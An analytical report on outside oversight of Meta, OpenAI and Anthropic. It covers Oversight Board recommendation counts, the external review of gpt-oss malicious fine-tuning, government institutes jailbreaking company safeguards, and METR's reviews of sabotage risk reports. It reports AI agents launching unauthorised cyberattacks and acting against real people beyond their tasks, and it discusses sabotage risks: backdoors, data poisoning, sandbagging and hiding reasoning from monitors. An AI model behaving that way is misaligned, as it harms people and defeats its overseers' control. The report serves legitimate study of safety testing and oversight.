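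The other video altered a television interview with a Muslim activist to ridicule her. Meta had automatically closed both the report and the appeal. The Board asked Meta to look for signs of AI manipulation when deciding which reports to review first. Meta has until mid-November to respond.

### Counting the recommendations Meta has adopted

The Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), in a copy from September 2026, lists more than 250 recommendations, 60% of them "implemented or in progress". Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* gives over 300 recommendations, of which Meta had "ultimately implemented" 75%, but does not explain who counted them or how. The home page may be out of date, but it is still odd that the higher percentage is supposed to cover only finished work when the lower one includes work in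 progress.

Meta and the Board keep separate records of the Board's recommendations. Meta gives each recommendation one label for its answer and another for its progress. An answer of "implementing in part" means Meta agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, something related to it. "Assessing feasibility" means Meta has not decided whether to act, but it can still list the recommendation as "in progress".

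These definitions make a large difference. Meta's table contains 21 answers dated between January and early June 2026:

| Meta's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 4 |
| Implementing in part | 9 |
| Work Meta already does | 4 |
| Assessing feasibility | 3 |
| No further action | 1 |

Of 21 recommendations from the Board, Meta promised to implement 19% in full and 62% at least in part. Adding work that Meta says it already does brings the figure to 81%. Counting everything "in progress" gives 90%, although Meta had not marked any of the 21 as complete.

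"Work Meta already does" is the hardest category to interpret. The recommendation changed nothing if Meta was already doing the work, but if Meta is wrong about that, it has closed the recommendation without fixing the problem. The Board sensibly keeps its own record of implementation. *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes how a committee of members checks Meta's progress against public and internal data. The committee has a separate category for work that Meta says it has done but has published no proof of. It also distinguishes full from partial implementation, which the headline figure of 60% does not.

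Meta's table also seems to be out of date. In June 2026 it still listed all three Biden recommendations as in progress, although Meta had declared the first one complete in April 2024. Meta had not marked as complete any of the 57 recommendations it had answered since the start of 2025. Some of that work may be slow, and some may be finished but not recorded. Meta now reports on its progress twice a year instead of every quarter, a change it says it agreed with the Board so that staff could spend more time on the work.

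Both records come from organisations that benefit from a high figure, which makes the Board look influential and Meta look responsive. Neither record can show what Meta would have done without the Board. An independent study could compare Meta's rules with those of YouTube, TikTok and X, which faced the same elections and AI tools without such a board. It would also need to weight the recommendations by importance.

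### The overhaul of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, including what users may say about immigration and gender identity. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also announced that Meta would end its American fact-checking programme, and argued that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to one another's posts.

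These changes were much larger than any the Board had recommended, and Meta did not need its consent. The Board can overrule Meta's decision on a post, but Meta can still rewrite the rule for judging the next one. The Board's main response came in April, when it accused Meta of acting "hastily", as reported in CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

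Meta answered 17 of the Board's recommendations on 20 June 2025, including several about the overhaul. The Board wanted Meta to study how the new rules might harm LGBT people, immigrants and people in poorer regions, to reduce those harms, and to report every six months. It also asked Meta to drop the word "transgenderism" from its policy and to keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking. Meta said it was assessing the feasibility of all of these. It gave that answer to 12 of the 17 recommendations, and its table still showed the same answer for all 12 almost a year later.

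The three recommendations that Meta accepted in full were milder. Meta agreed to explain its rule on hateful ideologies more clearly, give its reviewers more examples, and consult outsiders when it checks its lists of slurs. It rejected another recommendation outright. Under Meta's guidance, reviewers presume that an attack on a group refers only to a minority of its members unless the post says otherwise, and the Board wanted them to presume the opposite.

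As with Axon's Taser drone, the outsiders objected to a plan the chief executive had publicly committed to. Meta had made no such commitment to its old manipulated-media rule and was already revising it when the Board criticised it.

Meta did later ask the Board about part of the overhaul, requesting an opinion in November 2025 on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board did not oppose the expansion, but advised Meta to exclude or delay the rollout in countries with repressive governments, armed conflicts, approaching elections or a history of organised disinformation. The Board also doubted that the notes could be Meta's main defence against misinformation, because they appear late and in small numbers. Meta confirmed that a post loses no reach when it receives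 a note.

In June 2026 Meta said it would implement this advice in part. By September it planned to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the Board again warned of the risks while acknowledging benefits for free expression, according to FinanzNachrichten (2026). The Board may have influenced where and how fast Meta expands the system, but Meta had already decided to replace fact-checkers in the United States.

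### The Board in 2026 and its critics

Meta considered abandoning the Board in 2026, according to Social Media Today, which cited the newsletter Platformer. In May the Board announced another $13 million from Meta, enough to secure its operations through 2028. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The new sum is less than half the minimum for one of those years, so the Board may have to draw on reserves or shrink.

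Critics have long argued that a body funded by Meta can't be a real check on it. The Board replies that the trust separates it from the company. This is a good answer for money already in the trust, which Meta cannot withdraw over a ruling, but a weaker one for the next payment, as the events of 2026 showed. The members know roughly when the money will run out and that Meta will decide whether to replace it.

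There is no obvious sign that this has made them timid. The deepfake rulings came four months after the new funding. In October the co-chairs issued a statement on election integrity (Oversight Board, 2026) that addressed how Meta had handled content about Brazil's elections and the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Donald Trump. Meta blamed technical faults for the removals, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

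The Board has also begun to study AI models themselves. In 2026 it published an assessment of whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, stifle political speech. On 1 October it announced research on how platforms can use these models to moderate posts without violating human rights (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The research is meant to guide the whole industry, but companies can ignore it.

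Critics also often say that the Board decides too few cases and takes too long. It ruled on the Biden clip about nine months after the user posted it. The decision on the Haifa video took about as long, but the war it concerned had lasted twelve days, so any label would have come too late to help people who saw the video during the fighting.

The Board replies that it chooses difficult cases and uses them to recommend changes to rules that apply to billions of users. This is reasonable, since no panel could review more than a tiny fraction of Meta's decisions. But it means the Board's wider influence depends on recommendations that Meta can reject.

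## Outside review of OpenAI's safety tests for its open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Before the release, it asked outside experts to criticise its method for estimating the worst misuse of the larger model. The timing mattered because a company can't correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights in the way Meta can rewrite a rule after its Oversight Board criticises it, or label a post months late. OpenAI and METR have both published counts of how many of the experts' recommendations the company adopted, a record AI companies rarely provide.

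### Why the review had to come before release

When a model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the company can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it at any time. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it could do neither once the weights were released, and that attackers could retrain the model to stop refusing or to do more harm. Sam Altman postponed the release in July 2025 to allow more safety testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

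Refusals offer little protection in an open model, because an attacker can train them away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that developers had estimated the harm from recent open models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The team instead used a procedure OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

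If OpenAI had trained the malicious version badly, it would have scored lower than a real attacker's version, making the estimate too low, and the company might have discovered this only after the weights were public. After the release, anyone could test the model with complete access, and METR ran its own capability tests, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the weights, whatever the tests found.

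An irreversible release matters less if equally capable models are already public. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss, and concluded that the release would add little risk. But Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such releases could make open models dangerously capable even if each release added only a little.

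### Why OpenAI chose a methodology review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work. In independent evaluations, outside teams test early versions of a model with their own methods. For GPT-5 they examined, among other things, how well the model could work autonomously, deceive its overseers and carry out cyberattacks. Some teams have received access to a model's written reasoning, or to versions with fewer safeguards. In expert probing, specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and rate how much it would help them or a novice. The third form is methodology review, for which OpenAI's only example is gpt-oss.

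OpenAI saw little point in asking outsiders to repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That is a fair argument about the training, but outsiders can test a malicious version that OpenAI has already trained. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran such a test for biology. OpenAI describes no similar outside test for cybersecurity, so the methodology review was the main outside check there.

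### What the reviewers saw and could publish

OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies how AI agents exploit software vulnerabilities. SecureBio had supplied some of the biology tests, so it was not fully independent of the work.

The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model. They also had an hour to question the paper's authors. According to METR's summary of the review (2025), OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their comments. This timing let the reviewers influence those experiments, but it also meant that they gave their advice before seeing how gpt-oss itself performed.

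OpenAI calls the review a "multi-week process" but gives no dates. It accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the attempt to draw out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days, however serious the flaw. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited ideas for safeguards. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the hypothetical attacker in its tests.

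OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the findings. METR takes no such payment, and OpenAI has not published what, if anything, it paid SecureBio and Kang for the review.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary. It accepted similar terms when it evaluated another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. These require OpenAI's written approval before publication and make the assessor's own work and the contract's terms confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its approval to those grounds, which in effect lets it veto publication.

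### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

| Recommendations | Who counted | Total | Adopted | High-urgency | High-urgency adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all three reviewers | OpenAI | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| From METR alone | METR | 17 | 8, plus 1 in part | 6 | 5, plus 1 in part |

OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations by either count, and a larger share of the urgent ones. METR writes that OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The counts presumably differ by one because METR considers one recommendation only partly addressed.

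The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five in total, but subtracting METR's six urgent recommendations from OpenAI's twelve leaves six urgent ones for those two reviewers. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, but it doesn't explain its count. It also says it acted on eleven recommendations but lists only ten.

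METR's breakdown shows that OpenAI was more willing to improve the experiments it had planned than to add new ones. The company adopted five of METR's seven recommendations for drawing out the model's dangerous abilities, but only two of its six for additional tests. It also met one of three requests for other information and did not adopt METR's single suggestion for a safeguard.

### What OpenAI adopted

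Several of the recommendations OpenAI adopted concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR focused on it because o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore decide whether OpenAI classed the model as High under its Preparedness Framework.

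METR asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran it on all the models. This made the models look less dangerous, so the review did not only push OpenAI towards more alarming results.

METR also recommended training the malicious version on material more like the test. OpenAI added such material, and the model still fell short of the experts. This is probably the most useful of the recorded changes, because it answered the objection that the model had failed only because it lacked practice. But OpenAI might have made the change anyway. Wallace and colleagues write that they added the material because, in their own early experiments, the model was furthest below expert level in the skill being tested.

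Other changes took less work. For example, OpenAI stated its assumptions about the attacker's money and expertise more clearly and explained how it had calculated the expert baselines. Roughly six of the ten changes on OpenAI's list involved new experiments or analysis, and the rest mainly improved the written account.

### What OpenAI declined or adopted only in part

OpenAI has publicly explained why it declined three urgent recommendations, but not why it declined the other eight that it did not adopt. METR says OpenAI did give it reasons for declining the ones METR had made.

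One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI tried a version of this in cybersecurity but declined to rerun all the tests because it expected little gain. The cybersecurity results somewhat support that expectation, since none of the extra methods raised scores by more than four percentage points. OpenAI lists the recommendation as both adopted and declined, so "partly adopted" is a better description.

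OpenAI also refused to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. A reviewer had argued that the test covered the real risk imperfectly, and OpenAI replied that it provided a signal the other tests did not. Keeping the test helped to keep OpenAI's models below High, because they failed it. But every model also fell short of the expert baseline on a new test that OpenAI added, which was based on unpublished laboratory procedures. METR had asked OpenAI to justify ProtocolQA, not to remove it. A company can't adopt every recommendation when reviewers want different things, so adopting all of them would not be a sensible goal.

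The third proposal was to measure how much an open model could help with tasks that closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused the questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little. That is a reasonable answer about those tests, but they mostly use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so they cannot show much about requests that a closed model would refuse.

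### The dispute over what counts as High

The most important of METR's recommendations that OpenAI did not fully adopt was to give clear criteria, with reasons, for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, possible threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again after the paper appeared, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

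OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, while METR calls it partially addressed. METR's description seems fairer, because OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but outsiders still cannot tell which results would have put gpt-oss in the High category. For example, on another biology test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63% but missed the experts' consensus score of 80%, so whether the models reached expert level depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. METR proposed that OpenAI at least share its thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before testing.

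OpenAI requested only one material cut from METR's summary, and it concerned the same recommendation. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference to the draft because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but readers cannot see the comparison. They also cannot tell how much the reviewers' suggestions changed the scores, or whether any of the suggestions might have affected the decision to release.

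OpenAI chose the three reviewers, limited what they could recommend, wrote the only account that covers all of them, and approved METR's summary. The overall figure for how many recommendations OpenAI adopted is therefore weak evidence of its openness to criticism. METR's summary is more credible where it disagrees with OpenAI, because the company could have blocked it and did not. But the summary appeared on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the models' release, too late for anyone to use it to argue for a delay.

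OpenAI writes that it engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method, but METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls METR's contribution "input" to OpenAI's risk assessment. "Input" is more accurate, because METR did not rerun the experiments or endorse the conclusion of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group that gpt-oss was below High.

### Whether OpenAI repeated the practice in 2026

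In November 2025 OpenAI said it hoped to use methodology reviews in other cases where outsiders could not practically run the tests. There is no public sign that it did so in 2026. METR's list of its work up to November 2026 includes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an attempt to defeat the company's internal monitoring, but no second methodology review. OpenAI may have commissioned reviews that were confidential or were done by someone other than METR. During the same period METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

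OpenAI may also have had less reason for such a review. It listed no new open-weight models among its releases from late September to early November 2026, and outsiders can test closed models directly before launch. SecureBio, one of the gpt-oss reviewers, tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way before its release on 17 November.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a timetable of its outside testing, which the gpt-oss record lacks. SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filtering system switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in one biological misuse test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request, so the fault affected a second layer of protection. SecureBio found the fault by running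 the model, which a review of OpenAI's test plan would not have involved.

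## Government institutes that test companies' safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments but have no right to demand them. They need the company's agreement, just as SecureBio needed OpenAI's to test GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of their work involves attacking a company's safeguards to find weaknesses before criminals or terrorists do. Companies have made some well-documented repairs as a result, though to their products more than to the policies behind them.

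### How the institutes came to test models

Britain created its institute, AISI, in 2023, and early access to new models has since become an important part of the country's approach to AI safety, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI is a directorate of the British science department.

The American institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after their public release, as Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported. NIST expected the institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The Trump administration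 later renamed it CAISI, and the testing continued.

Neither institute licenses models or can stop a release. A company may decline to share a model, and if the testers find a serious fault, the company decides how to respond. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards.

Governments can offer security expertise, and Anthropic singles out their skill in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how attackers might operate. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Staff with security clearances can in principle compare a model's abilities with classified information about real attackers, which few nonprofits could do. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions clearances or classified information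 in its account of the testing, so it is unclear how much this advantage has mattered.

### What the testers could see

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI described its work with the institutes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and Anthropic described its own in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Anthropic had both institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

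| Kind of access | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Non-public prototypes | Several early versions of the classifiers |
| Less protected models | Versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from no protection to full protection |
| Internal rules | Guidance on biological misuse | Lists of prohibited requests and criteria for judging answers |
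| Signals from the safeguards | Written reasoning of the models that monitor users | Classifier scores |
| Other help | Some protections and account bans switched off | Design documents and known vulnerabilities |
| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily at critical times |

This was far more than most outside evaluators get. With some protections switched off, the testers could examine one layer of the defences at a time. They could also see from the signals how close a failed attack had come to working. Real attackers would have none of this help, and OpenAI says some of the failures would be much harder for them to find.

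### What the companies fixed

AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its rules, and training its classifiers further. AISI then tested again. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger as a result. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account.

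CAISI looked for ordinary security holes in ChatGPT Agent and found two new ones. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the holes useless to attackers, and a shorter test might have ended with that conclusion. After more work, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

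Anthropic patched several weaknesses that the institutes found. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability instead of blocking only that attack. This is probably the most substantial change in either account.

The link between review and result is much clearer here than for OpenAI's well-being council or even Axon's board, because the testers reported specific weaknesses and the companies then fixed them. But the companies wrote both accounts, which NIST (2025) cited as evidence of CAISI's achievements and to which AISI also referred readers. OpenAI writes that "some" reports led to each kind of fix but does not say how many led to none. Neither company gives the success rate of attacks before and after the fixes. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, which might have uncovered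 some of the same problems.

Neither company reports any change to its safety framework. OpenAI's "policy enforcement" fixes changed how it applied its existing rules. AISI tested for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it, so the tests could show whether the safeguards enforced those policies, but not whether OpenAI prohibited the right things. The institutes came closer to reviewing policy at Anthropic. They questioned its assumptions about evidence, monitoring and rapid response, and identified places where its account of the threats might need more support. Anthropic calls this invaluable but names no policy it changed as a result.

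### The White House tightens its control over CAISI

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times, that relied largely on unnamed sources.

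CAISI continued to test models internally. Its next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director. By October the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new name is consistent with that order.

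That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. In November two former government officials told AP that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

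CAISSI no longer publishes its own assessments of particular models, which outsiders would need to check a company's claims. Some of its other work is still published, so AP's report that the institute has stopped publishing its research is too broad. In October CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules. The same month the company Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the institute. Scale tried the test on about 30 models and found that they mostly answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

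The administration also kept secret the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, the public cannot tell what the companies agreed to or what should happen if a model does badly. The administration also has not said how it will monitor the separate White House accord on self-policing.

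### American limits on British access

The White House also affected what AISI could test. In September 2026 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

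AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, but it seems to have been following the American request. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

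In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident that AISI's access would continue, but added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

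### AISI's findings on OpenAI's newest models

Unlike CAISSI, AISI still publishes results for named models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would attack targets outside a cybersecurity exercise when told only to complete the exercise. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt on its own, and simulated the surroundings with other AI models so that nobody was harmed. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

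AISI had good reason to simulate everything, because in August it had reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. Government testers can evidently make the same kind of mistake as the companies they test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

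In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong defences and no way in left on purpose. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

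The result has important limits, most of which AISI listed itself. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one common Windows protection was off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but called the result a significant step up.

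OpenAI's reply is the nearest thing to a public disagreement between an institute and a company. OpenAI did not dispute the result, but said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*). Both can be right, because AISI measured what the model could do without safeguards and OpenAI was describing the product that customers can use. The Zero Energy test did not settle how dangerous that product is, because it did not test the released version with its safeguards on.

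The main response came from government. AISI gave its findings to the prime minister before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. The NCSC urged British organisations to reassess their defences. OpenAI announced no change to the model or its safety framework in response.

### How independent the institutes are

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither can lose a paying client by publishing unfavourable findings. But companies could stop giving them access to models. Britain has particular reason to worry about this because it has no major AI developer of its own, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AISI to play a leading role in international AI safety, which would be difficult without new models to test. There is no obvious sign that the risk of losing access has softened AISI's reports. Its September findings on GPT-6 Astra were unflattering, and OpenAI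 still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November.

In the United States, political control is now the larger problem. A secret finding may still lead a company to fix its model, but the public cannot know whether it did. OpenAI has called for a stronger institute. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, as part of a single national set of rules. OpenAI may value the institute's work, but it also has an interest in dealing with one regulator instead of many states.

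Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating AI safety as a national security matter pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. Experts on weapons and hacking are better suited to testing safeguards against terrorists than to judging how a chatbot should treat a distressed teenager.

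## METR's written reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its reviews for Anthropic, METR judges whether the evidence and reasoning in the company's risk report support the conclusion. Unlike the government institutes, it does not attack safeguards in these reviews. METR published four of them between October 2025 and October 2026, and a fifth in November. For the first three, it disclosed how its objections changed after Anthropic revised the text, so readers can see what the criticism achieved.

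### Why Anthropic asks for reviews

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released the report on 28 October 2025 with METR's review and another by two of its own employees.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, made risk reports a regular duty, due every three to six months. Its wording on outside review was weak. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Anthropic as saying it would "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews. He reads the whole document as a plan the company can change at any time, not as a set of commitments.

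Later versions are more specific. In April, version 3.2 authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic (2026). This lets someone other than Anthropic's managers start a review, although the Trust is part of the company's governance. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has separate provisions on selecting reviewers, on the timing of their work and their access, and on the content of reviews.

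METR still called the process a pilot in May 2026, three months after version 3.0 took effect, so its first three reviews are better understood as trials of the process than as evidence that Anthropic was complying with an established rule.

### How METR grades a risk report

METR receives an unredacted draft of the risk report, usually along with internal documents such as Anthropic's own review of it. A small team then asks Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel and follows up on the answers in writing or on calls.

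For the pilot, METR also drew up an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the argument depends on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR asked, for example, whether the company had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous ability, whether the model had ever deliberately done badly on a test, and whether it had abilities that METR's version could not reach. Several items concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If Anthropic had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model might have learned to leave them out, and people monitoring its reasoning would learn much less.

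METR then splits the report into its main claims and grades each one on three points:

- Adequacy of information: whether Anthropic explains the evidence clearly, or leaves gaps that it could easily fill by sharing more.
- Analytical rigour: whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic is realistic about how strong its evidence is.
- Agreement: whether METR believes the claim, using evidence from the report or from elsewhere.

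It also lists its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably change it.

METR decides whether an issue is critical by asking whether it still accepts the conclusion, which it may do for reasons Anthropic never gave. METR can therefore find no critical issues in a badly argued report if it already has good grounds for thinking the model is safe, as happened in May 2026.

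METR also reviews the redactions. It checks how much Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness is reasonable, and whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements. This is useful because ordinary readers can't see the removed text. METR found the redactions in the pilot reasonable. It found five redactions in the next report, and thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

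### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic sent METR the draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025. The report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and considered nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe later on, such as hiding back doors in code or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic's case rested largely on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

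An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says that the published report addressed many of its earlier objections. The drop in the totals doesn't show how many issues Anthropic fixed in the report, because it dealt with some in conversation or correspondence and some of the issues in the final version were new.

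In the pilot, Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is probably the best evidence in any of the reviews that outside questions helped, because Anthropic found its mistake only when METR pressed it. METR also recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind, and Anthropic proposed steps towards this for future models.

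The discovery contributed to METR's main remaining disagreement. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory have learned to act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything about them, and that Anthropic's tests might have missed such behaviour. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model was not very capable, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

METR didn't want to rely on Anthropic's answers alone, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is sound and METR could easily use it on a larger scale.

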